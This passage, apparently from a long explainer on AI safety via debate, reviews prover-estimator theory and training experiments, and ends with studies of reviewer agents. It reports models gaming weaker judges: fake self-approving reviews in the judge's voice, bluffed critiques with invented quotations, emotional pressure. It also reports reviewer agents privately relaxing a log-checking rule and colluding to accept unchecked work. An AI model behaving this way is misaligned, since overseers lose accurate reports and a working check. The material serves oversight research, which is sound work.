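This works only if Bob can't make a large error about the main claim without making a noticeable error about some subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims change his probability for the main claim by at most ρ × ε. The developers choose a value of ρ and set r = 1/ρ. In the example, errors of 40 points about each study produced an error of 60 points about the majority. The true value of ρ there is 1.5, which is within the limit of 2 that r = ½ allows. In the earlier example of a field where two thirds of the papers support a conclusion, ρ is 4, because a quarter of those papers would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

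An argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be true has a ρ of 100. Suppose that all the steps are true but the developers have again set r = ½. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false because exactly one step is false, and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being true, and his estimates are perfectly consistent. Alice gets nothing from the opening payment or the consistency check, and only 0.01 from the judge.

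Now suppose the argument is obfuscated, so that one of the 100 steps is false and nobody knows which. Bob can give the same estimates. If Alice picks a step at random and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Bob has defeated the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. But he has also nearly defeated the true argument, which earns Alice only 0.01, when a stable one would have earned her at least 0.25. The protocol cannot distinguish the two arguments, so it rejects both.

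The error in the 2025 version was in the definition of stability, which limited Bob's errors about each subclaim given his answers to the others. If Bob must give each of 100 steps at least a 99% chance given that the earlier ones hold, he must give the whole argument at least about 37%. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability instead, which allows him to give the whole argument zero, as he did above. Far fewer arguments are stable under this definition.

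### The guarantees

One of the two main results proved in the revised paper is a completeness theorem: an honest Alice has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful Bob is. This holds for all but a small share of questions, provided her arguments are ρ-stable and she can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up.

The soundness theorem covers every possible Alice, including one who uses unstable arguments and subclaims that nobody can solve. For each of them there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

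(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is as small as the developers like, at the price of a larger Bob. An Alice who is always wrong can therefore earn no more than η. Stability matters for whether the protocol is useful, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing from its absence.

Together, the theorems imply that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium that she leads, or more than 95% if ε is 1%. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly using Alice's. Bob starts by treating all combinations as equally likely. Whenever some test based on Alice's abilities can distinguish his estimates from the truth, the proof shifts the estimates to defeat that test. After a limited number of shifts, no such test remains, and Alice can no longer predict the direction of Bob's errors well enough to exploit them.

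Developers cannot run this procedure, because each shift requires the correct answers. The theorem shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but developers have to find him through training instead.

The upper limit on Bob's size is also large. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, the opening reward is 1/4,096, so η must be about 1 in 400,000. The limit grows with 1/η², which is about 170 billion here, and with eight to the power of the number of subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The size Bob actually needs may be much smaller. The equilibrium theorem also assumes that stability and Alice's ability to answer the subclaims each fail on at most about 1 in 400,000 questions. Such rare failures matter because the judge's round has a weight of 1, thousands of times the reward for honesty.

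The protocol still compares well with choosing subclaims at random. With 30 subclaims at each of five levels, a random search would find a single flaw about once in 24 million debates. If the argument has a ρ of 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 1,000 debates before it gives a useful training signal.

### Where stable arguments might come from

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarises the 2025 version's method for making arguments stable. If each claim at the bottom of an argument has enough independent evidence, Alice can replace each one with a majority vote over its evidence. This is John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

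Voting helps much less under the corrected definition. Suppose a unanimous vote supports each step in the earlier argument with 100 necessary steps. In each combination, Bob picks one step at random and makes half of its evidence false. Each piece of evidence is then wrong only 0.5% of the time, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is about 200 however much evidence each step has. The argument is stable only if the conclusion itself rests on a broad body of evidence, as in the example of the scientific field.

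Voting also creates a safety risk, because the vote can be wrong. Suppose each piece of evidence misleads the judge 5% of the time. With 21 independent pieces, the chance that most of them mislead is about one in a billion. If all 21 rely on the same flawed source, the chance is 5%, and adding more evidence from that source does not reduce it. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note from August 2026, points out that checking the pieces one at a time cannot distinguish these cases, since each piece has the same error rate in both. Even a weak correlation limits how much additional evidence can help. At a correlation of 0.01, any amount of evidence is worth at most 100 independent pieces, and by the note's worst-case bound, the vote could then be wrong about 0.2% of the time.

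The note suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and distrusting the vote when the correlation is too high, though a prover could first build up a record of low correlation. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already listed as open the underlying problem of whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

Some restriction of this kind may be unavoidable. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single untrusted model that proves its work to a checker, which rarely consults human judgement. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work for every computation. If a result depends on each of many unpredictable judgements, the checker has to verify them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi's method therefore requires results that stay the same when a small share of the judgements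 are wrong. If 1% of the judgements would have to be wrong to change the result, about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong judgement. The impossibility proof covers a single prover and does not settle what two debaters could do, but the same obstacle makes obfuscated arguments hard to refute. Using a single prover removes the need to assume two equally able debaters, one of them truthful.

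Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest dividing the work by type of claim. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, so debaters could write them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This division would leave out long chains of informal reasoning, which were the hard cases in the human debates.

### Barnes's criticism

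Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. The 2026 revision keeps the title, though its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

She thought obfuscation might not matter for two reasons. First, it might be rare in practice, because such arguments are hard to build or because true claims usually have short, stable arguments. She admitted that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. Debaters can understand the proof of a primality test this well, but not the claims about the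 factors of RSA-2048. Prover-estimator debate does not try to distinguish these cases.

Irving agreed with her and said his team hoped to run more debates with people and build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments, since most experiments after 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving on debate, was less convinced. He suggested that many people had thought obfuscation threatened soundness and should update on a proof that it threatens only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. A judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty is accepting the honest ones among them. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples.

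The 100-step example supports Barnes on this point, because the true argument and the obfuscated one earn almost the same. The protocol still improves on a judge who rejects every long argument, because it accepts stable ones. The value of this improvement depends on how many important questions have long, stable arguments. Barnes mentioned translation learned without paired texts as a likely exception, and Pfau proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook used one theorem to prove another. The evidence in Pfau's test would be a sense of what makes a proof natural, and it is hard to say what independent evidence of that would look like.

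Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the protocol assumes the debaters have similar abilities, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or her reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob cannot defend against. This is the informed oversight problem again, with Bob as the overseer.

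Consistent human bias is also a threat. Suppose judges always find cheerful claims plausible. Alice chooses the wording of the subclaims, so she can force Bob to contradict either the judge or himself, and she gains at his expense either way. Irving accepted that such a bias can make the whole scheme unsafe before the rules of debate have any effect.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

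Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models on the protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover defended a claim that a given answer was correct. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of the human judge.

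Guan and Hou updated the estimator every training round to lower its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the truth. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. They updated the prover every fifth round with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Updating the estimator (the follower) more often than the prover (the leader) matches the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who want the estimator to play close to its best response whenever the prover changes.

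Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy stayed almost flat, so its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave estimates close to 50% at every level even though it had access to the passage.

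Guan and Hou's experiment is too weak to support their conclusion that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what gradient-based training can learn, and that the failure is not merely a matter of scale. The main runs lasted at most 100 rounds, with one prover update every five rounds, so the prover received at most 20 updates, under a penalty for moving away from its starting point. A flat divergence is therefore unsurprising. The prover hardly moved, which also contradicts the abstract's claim that agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

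The rewards also differed from those in the theory. The estimator learned from labels on individual subclaims, but overseers would lack these labels on the tasks that call for recursive oversight. The prover earned part of its reward for reaching correct final answers. Successful training would therefore have shown little about the zero-sum payoffs in the theorems.

Guan and Hou acknowledge most of these limits. They used small models and shallow debates, had little computing power (the largest run took four days for 120 rounds), and did not test obfuscated arguments. They recommend first making the judge's labels reliable, then training the estimator alone, and then training both models together. Their results show that small models are poor at splitting claims and estimating probabilities, so researchers have to solve those problems before they can test incentives.

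Training can change how debaters perform on the same questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael used ordinary debates on QuALITY. Their initial model won 31% of rounds against other checkpoints, while the fully trained one won 67% and quoted more evidence from the passage. Kenton and colleagues have since trained debaters on a much larger scale. Neither project used the prover-estimator payoffs, which may be harder to learn from because the reward for honesty is small. With ρ = 4 and two levels, an Alice who is always right receives 1/64 more than one who is always wrong. If the payoff from a single debate typically varies by 0.5 around its average, that difference reaches twice the statistical error after about 4,000 debates.

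*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight. An earlier paper by Chen, Chen and colleagues, *AI safety by debate via regret minimization* (2023), shows how difficult that learning could be. It treats debate as a game that two players repeat many times. A player's external regret is how much better it would have done by using the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, throughout.

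A learner cannot try every strategy, because there are about 2¹⁷⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 English words. Even with a powerful AI system that finds the best response to everything the opponent has done so far, known results show that an efficient learner would need a number of rounds that grows with the square root of the number of strategies, or about 2⁸⁵⁰. Learning becomes possible if the system adds random noise to the payoffs before it picks its best response, which stops an opponent from predicting and exploiting the choice.

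Chen, Chen and colleagues show how to use a noisy system of this kind to minimise internal regret, a stricter quantity that compares each strategy the player used with every possible replacement for it. If both players do this, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which their choices may depend on each other and neither can gain by replacing one of its strategies with another. In a constant-sum game, this gives each player its minmax payoff on average. But in the mutual-review game at the start, constant mutual approval is also a correlated equilibrium, so low regret does not rule it out.

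These guarantees assume a system that can search all possible texts for a nearly best response, whereas a training update only makes a model slightly better. They also cover the average of all past play, but developers deploy the final model. Two debaters can have low regret while cycling forever between strategies that beat each other. Irving and colleagues feared a cycle of this kind, in which honest debaters lose the ability to expose lies.

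One practical advantage of prover-estimator debate is that developers don't need correct answers to check whether Alice is often wrong. If she is, her average payoff should fall below a known threshold. But the threshold is only valid if Bob's strategy is close to his best response. If Bob is badly trained, or avoids exploring strategies that would expose Alice, she can lie and still earn more than an honest prover would.

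## What happens when debaters are trained against a weaker judge

Guan and Hou's models barely changed during training, so their experiment provides little evidence about what debaters learn when training works. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained far more capable models on a simpler form of debate. They tested whether a critic can stop a policy from learning to exploit a weaker judge. In the main runs the critic largely did, but only because the team had found a way to stop it from exploiting the judge itself.

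### Three ways to reward the same model

The policy belonged to the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the team kept frozen during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The team chose this gap to imitate a future in which developers use each generation of models to supervise the training of the next.

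The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Each had a known answer, which the researchers hid from the players and the judge. They compared three ways of rewarding the policy:

- *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback): Alice writes a solution, and the judge votes on whether her final answer is correct.
- *Debate*: Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge then votes.
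- *RLVR* (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards): a program compares Alice's final answer with the known one. This gives a rough upper limit on what the other two methods could achieve.

In the debates, Alice and Bob were the same model with different prompts. Each reasoned privately before writing the text the judge saw. They split a fixed reward in proportion to the judge's eight votes. For deployment, the team would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's sole purpose was to make her reward more accurate.

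| Method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between RLAIF and RLVR, or about 45% of the gap. This gain is modest, and how accuracy changed after its peak matters more, because developers who don't have the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, but with one, her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

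### Measuring whether the judge still tracks the truth

Alice's reward rises both when her answers improve and when she fools the judge more often. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues measured how closely the judge's verdicts followed the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. In this invented example, Alice solves 75 of 100 problems both before and after she learns to hack the judge.

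| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 75) | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | 5 | 20 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 90% | 79% |
| MCC | 0.73 | 0.34 |

Alice's reward rises by a quarter although she gets no better at mathematics. Most verdicts are still right, because most of her answers are correct and the judge accepts them, but the MCC falls by more than half. The MCC would also fall if Bob persuaded the judge to reject good solutions, so a drop can indicate hacking by either player.

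The MCC fell steadily in the RLAIF runs but stayed stable for much longer in the debate runs. Slower learning may explain some of this difference. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep two-player training stable, and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. The three RLAIF runs differed only in their random seed, so they don't show how quickly Alice would hack the judge at the lower rate. Slower training is more likely to delay a peak than to raise it, so debate's higher peak is useful evidence even though the difference is small. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but note this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

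They also checked for the cycle of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. They matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Bob improved for about the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and no clear cycle appeared.

### What Alice learned without a critic

In the RLAIF runs, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions that approved her own work in the voice of the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Because the judge was frozen, this decline came entirely from changes in what Alice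 wrote.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type it at any point in the afternoon. Alice then wrote a long imaginary review in which Bob, who was not part of that run, found no flaws. The judge repeated her reasoning and accepted the answer.

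Tricks like this carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the RLVR policy did much better on those problems than on new ones, while the gap for RLAIF was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may be the same on every question, whereas a mathematical method works only on some. If so, a policy that can fool the judge on even a few training problems may learn to do so everywhere.

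The team tried two simpler defences without a critic. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, in the hope that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. Alice hacked this judge faster, because it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the second, Alice had to write short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster, possibly because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

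### How the critic won by length

Bob has an advantage over Alice because he sees her solution and can adapt his critique to it. In early runs without a length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe the longer text. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

A critic that always wins is harmful because training then stops favouring correct answers. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so Alice's average reward is 0.5 higher when she is right. If Bob's critiques reduce both rates to 2%, her average reward is the same whether she is right or wrong.

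The team solved this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Bob could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. Bob now won mainly by identifying steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. He also quibbled about the problems' wording, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real. This occasionally won him some votes but seldom a majority.

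Bob could still explain some real errors within the 100-word limit. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression. She tested a condition that any possible value must meet, then assumed that every value meeting it was possible. Bob pointed out that no positive numbers could produce the value she had chosen, and the judge ruled against her.

But some flaws take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit can suppress the hard-to-explain objection in Kovařík's example even when the payoffs are fully opposed. The limit also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses. Under the 150-word limit, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy remained stable.

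Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They accept Bob lying as long as his attacks improve Alice's first answer. They think he should act like a defence lawyer and make the strongest possible case regardless of guilt. They were disappointed that he also relied on capital letters and demands that the judge rule against Alice.

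### A weaker judge and a right of reply

In another set of runs, the team stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then barely solve the problems alone and had to rely more on the debate. The team also tried a longer version in which Alice replies to Bob before the judge votes.

The weakened judge's verdicts matched the truth best when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, less well with the critique alone, and worst with no critic. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Training against the weakened judge with a reply produced almost the same accuracy as training against the normal judge with only a critique. The reply made no difference for the normal judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

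The arguments did not improve in the same way. Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. When Alice did not reply, he easily swayed the weakened judge. When she did, she used capital letters and accusations, but the judge still went back to examining the mathematics. The reply may help by taking the last word away from Bob, even if its content is poor.

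### When instructions conflict with rewards

The researchers also tested whether training would correct players prompted to mislead the judge. They prompted Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first she made inexplicable leaps and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Training overrode the instruction both with and without a critic, and her accuracy rose to about its usual peak. In the RLAIF runs, she then began to hack the judge as before.

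When the team told both players to mislead the weakened judge, Alice was still about as accurate as in an ordinary debate, but Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the verdicts were less reliable. This difference fits their rewards. Alice could usually win more votes by ignoring her instruction and solving the problem, while Bob could follow his instruction and earn reward by inventing flaws in a correct solution.

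Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is probably easier to override than a goal a model acquired in earlier training. Still, the result fits the argument for constant-sum payoffs, as does Bob's growing refusal to confirm correct solutions, even when told to. Bob lost votes when he conceded, so these debaters did not settle into approving each other's work, and their main failure was judge hacking.

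### Knowing the truth and persuading the judge of it

Bob could learn to recognise correct solutions but had difficulty convincing the judge which ones were correct. The team froze Alice and used the known answers to train Bob in two ways. One version rewarded him when his own verdict was right, and he learned to judge solutions reasonably well. The other rewarded him when the judge reached the right verdict after reading his comments, and he improved only slowly.

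Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn which arguments work, or too reluctant to change its first opinion. Either problem would limit debate, because an honest critic helps only if the judge responds to honest arguments. Ordinary debate also does not reward Bob for supporting a correct solution.

The rules made Bob's task even harder. The judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, and a solution with a faulty step can end in the right answer, so when Bob found such a step, someone still had to work out whether the answer was wrong. The original case for debate relied on narrowing a dispute to one step that the judge could check, but here checking one step was often not enough.

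### A similar experiment in which the critic hacked the judge

Lennie Wells, Joan Velja and colleagues trained debaters at about the same time, with less reassuring results. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and their main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They used the harder problems from MATH, an older collection of competition questions. The proposer became more accurate during training. With the weaker judge, it ended up more accurate than a proposer trained without a critic but less accurate than one trained on the known answers.

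In the longer, four-turn debates, however, the judge's verdicts became much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same pattern appeared more slowly with a stronger judge.

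Accuracy rose even though the judge became less reliable. This is possible because the proposer's incentive depends on the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. If the judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct answers, but a correct answer is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one. Training can therefore improve the proposer as long as the critic does not close that gap.

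Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the difficulty of the task. Before training, the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions. They think this led Wells's team to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or pieces of words. The DeepMind model still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all of the policy's weights.

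Critique length was probably a factor too. Wells's critic had a limit of 768 tokens, which allows several times as many words as the longest critique in DeepMind's main runs. This gave it much more room to overwhelm the judge, as DeepMind's critic had done before the team imposed a limit. The two projects therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Wells and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because the main comparison used a single random seed.

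### Testing debate without training

Best-of-n sampling lets researchers study optimisation without changing a model's weights. Dewi Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored the debates. The researchers could then calculate which solution the proposer would pick as the best of n if the critic picked the most damaging of m critiques.

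Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution a score of 0.9 and a correct one 0.8. Without a critic, the proposer chooses the wrong solution. If the best critique lowers the scores to 0.3 and 0.6, the proposer chooses the correct one.

Something similar happened on programming problems. Without a critic, choosing from more solutions increased the proposer's chance of winning but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique prevented the decline, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on visual puzzles but did harm on formal proofs. Surprisingly, having the critic choose the most damaging of ten critiques instead of using a typical one made almost no difference.

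This seems to conflict with preliminary runs at DeepMind, in which training Alice against a frozen critic worked no better than RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob must train alongside Alice. Debates that permitted draws also did no better than RLAIF. The type of optimisation may explain the difference. Best-of-n selects a good answer to one question, whereas reinforcement learning gives Alice thousands of chances to find a trick that works against the same critic on every question. Gould's main tests also covered only 28 problems. A better critic may matter only when the proposer is optimised more strongly.

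Earlier studies mostly examined whether debate improves the judge's verdicts. In 2024, researchers found clear benefits when debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and mixed results when the debaters and judge had the same information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* then showed that training the debaters could also make the judge more accurate.

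In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with the stronger model in each pair as proposer and critic and the weaker one as judge. The critic could agree with the proposer. For comparison, they also tested consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer unopposed.

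Judges were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and wrong answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, which matters because training would reinforce those errors.

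Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct answers and the judge also checked the critic's claims for itself. One of the unsuccessful judges was gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It checked the work in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Instead, it summarised the critique as if it were testimony. A critic trained to win could easily mislead a judge with this habit.

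In the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique may therefore be enough for labelling answers, although Elasky and colleagues did not test whether rebuttals help during training. DeepMind's results suggest that they can when the judge is very weak.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and then described the main condition as a minimum level of judge capability. That capability cannot simply be the ability to solve the problem, because Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and still benefited from a critic, whereas gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit.

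### Tasks without checkable answers

Kenton and colleagues study debate because they expect developers to use AI to judge things that no program can score, such as open-ended research, writing and the maintainability of code. They expect people to design the debate rules and audit the results instead of judging each output. Their most useful finding for such tasks is that accuracy stayed near its peak without anyone using the known answers to decide when to stop training.

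The known answers did help the team design the debate. They could see that accuracy collapsed when Bob wrote without a word limit and recovered when he had one. On a task without known answers, developers could still tell from the rewards if a critic was winning nearly every debate. They would have more trouble noticing two players who mislead the judge about equally well, since the rewards might look balanced. The team suggests using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth while training smaller models. This could help developers choose rules such as word limits, but it would miss any errors that the stronger model shares with the judge.

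Mathematics also suits debate, because a debater can often show that a step is wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to find it much harder to separate sound arguments from persuasive ones when a question has no objective answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* presents a theoretical analysis in which even slightly unreliable feedback can disproportionately reduce the accuracy of what a model learns through debate.

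The problem remains with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject. They arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about it. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing from a single advocate did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

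The human result is encouraging, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time provides a weak reward, because the true side would win on average only about 15 percentage points more often than the false side. The debaters in this experiment were also not trained to win, so they had no chance to learn what persuades these judges.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested manipulative techniques that such debaters might discover. They asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two AI systems. In most of the debates, one side used one of these techniques: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on an early impression. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. Length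 had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, although the study was too small to confirm an effect for any single technique.

The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training would similarly reinforce whatever arguments win. DeepMind's critic learned to use length to its advantage without being instructed to, and people also seem to be at least somewhat swayed by length.

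Debate also protects the judge only if both models are trying to win. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before models become misaligned, and rewarding the players so that neither gains by starting to collude. Bob's refusal to concede supports the second proposal, but the team did not test models that already shared a goal before the debates began.

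## How agents that review each other learn to approve unchecked work

The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained almost stopped conceding, because each concession lost them votes. By contrast, agents that review each other's work often earn nothing extra for objecting. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang (2026) studied reviewers that earn reward for accurate verdicts, whether favourable or not. The agents followed the review rule at first, but most stopped within a few rounds.

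### A log that does not fit

In the game, which Luo and colleagues also use, two agents work through ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, while the software logs every tool call the agent makes. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. A reviewer must reject the work unless it has received the other agent's complete log, with nothing left out or summarised.

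An agent can send five messages of 200 characters each, or 1,000 characters in total, but a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000. The log therefore never arrives in full, and the rule allows only rejection. After the verdicts, each agent learns whether it judged the other's work correctly and writes a private note that it will see in later episodes. Each correct verdict adds 10 points to a total that both agents receive.

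No pair of agents accepted each other's work in the first episode, but both agents did so at some point in 93.6% of runs across ten models. Luo and colleagues compared the models on ten task sequences and found that the share of episodes with mutual acceptance ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, but its share was still 82%.

The verdicts became useless as a check. When Luo and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, reviewers without the log accepted about 81% of the faulty work and 71% of the correct work.

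### Open agreements and private notes

Shi and colleagues found that agents come to accept each other's work in two ways. Sometimes they agreed to it openly. In a version of the game run by Cahyono, for example, a Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In other runs, an agent relaxed the rule privately. One wrote in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted.

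The private route seems more common. Cahyono examined 45 pairs of agents, from three models, that had begun to accept each other's work. Only 9 had started with an explicit agreement.

The agents' notes also predict their verdicts. In the runs that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without a log. After such a note, an agent that had been rejecting work switched to accepting it in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

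Agents write these notes in response to the feedback. In Luo and colleagues' runs, an agent whose first rejection turned out to be "wrong" had a 30% chance of accepting next time, rising to 83% after the third such rejection. Cahyono also ran 45 pairs that received neither points nor feedback on their verdicts, and in 450 episodes these agents never accepted each other's work. This is good evidence that the scoring causes the change, but it does not separate the effect of the points from that of hearing that a verdict was wrong.

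### Why accepting pays

If the log has not arrived and the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. The Qwen model solves about 87% of its tasks, so accepting its work earns about 8.7 points and rejecting it earns about 1.3. An agent that follows the rule and rejects work without a log is told after most episodes that it was wrong.

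Because both agents receive the points for both verdicts, their average payoffs at p = 0.87 are as follows.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 17.4 each | 10 each |
| **A rejects** | 10 each | 2.6 each |

Each agent gains 7.4 points by accepting, whatever the other does. Mutual acceptance is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, and it gives both agents their highest payoff. Unlike in the earlier model of repeated reviews, neither agent gives anything up, so mutual acceptance requires no promise, threat or expectation of a returned favour.

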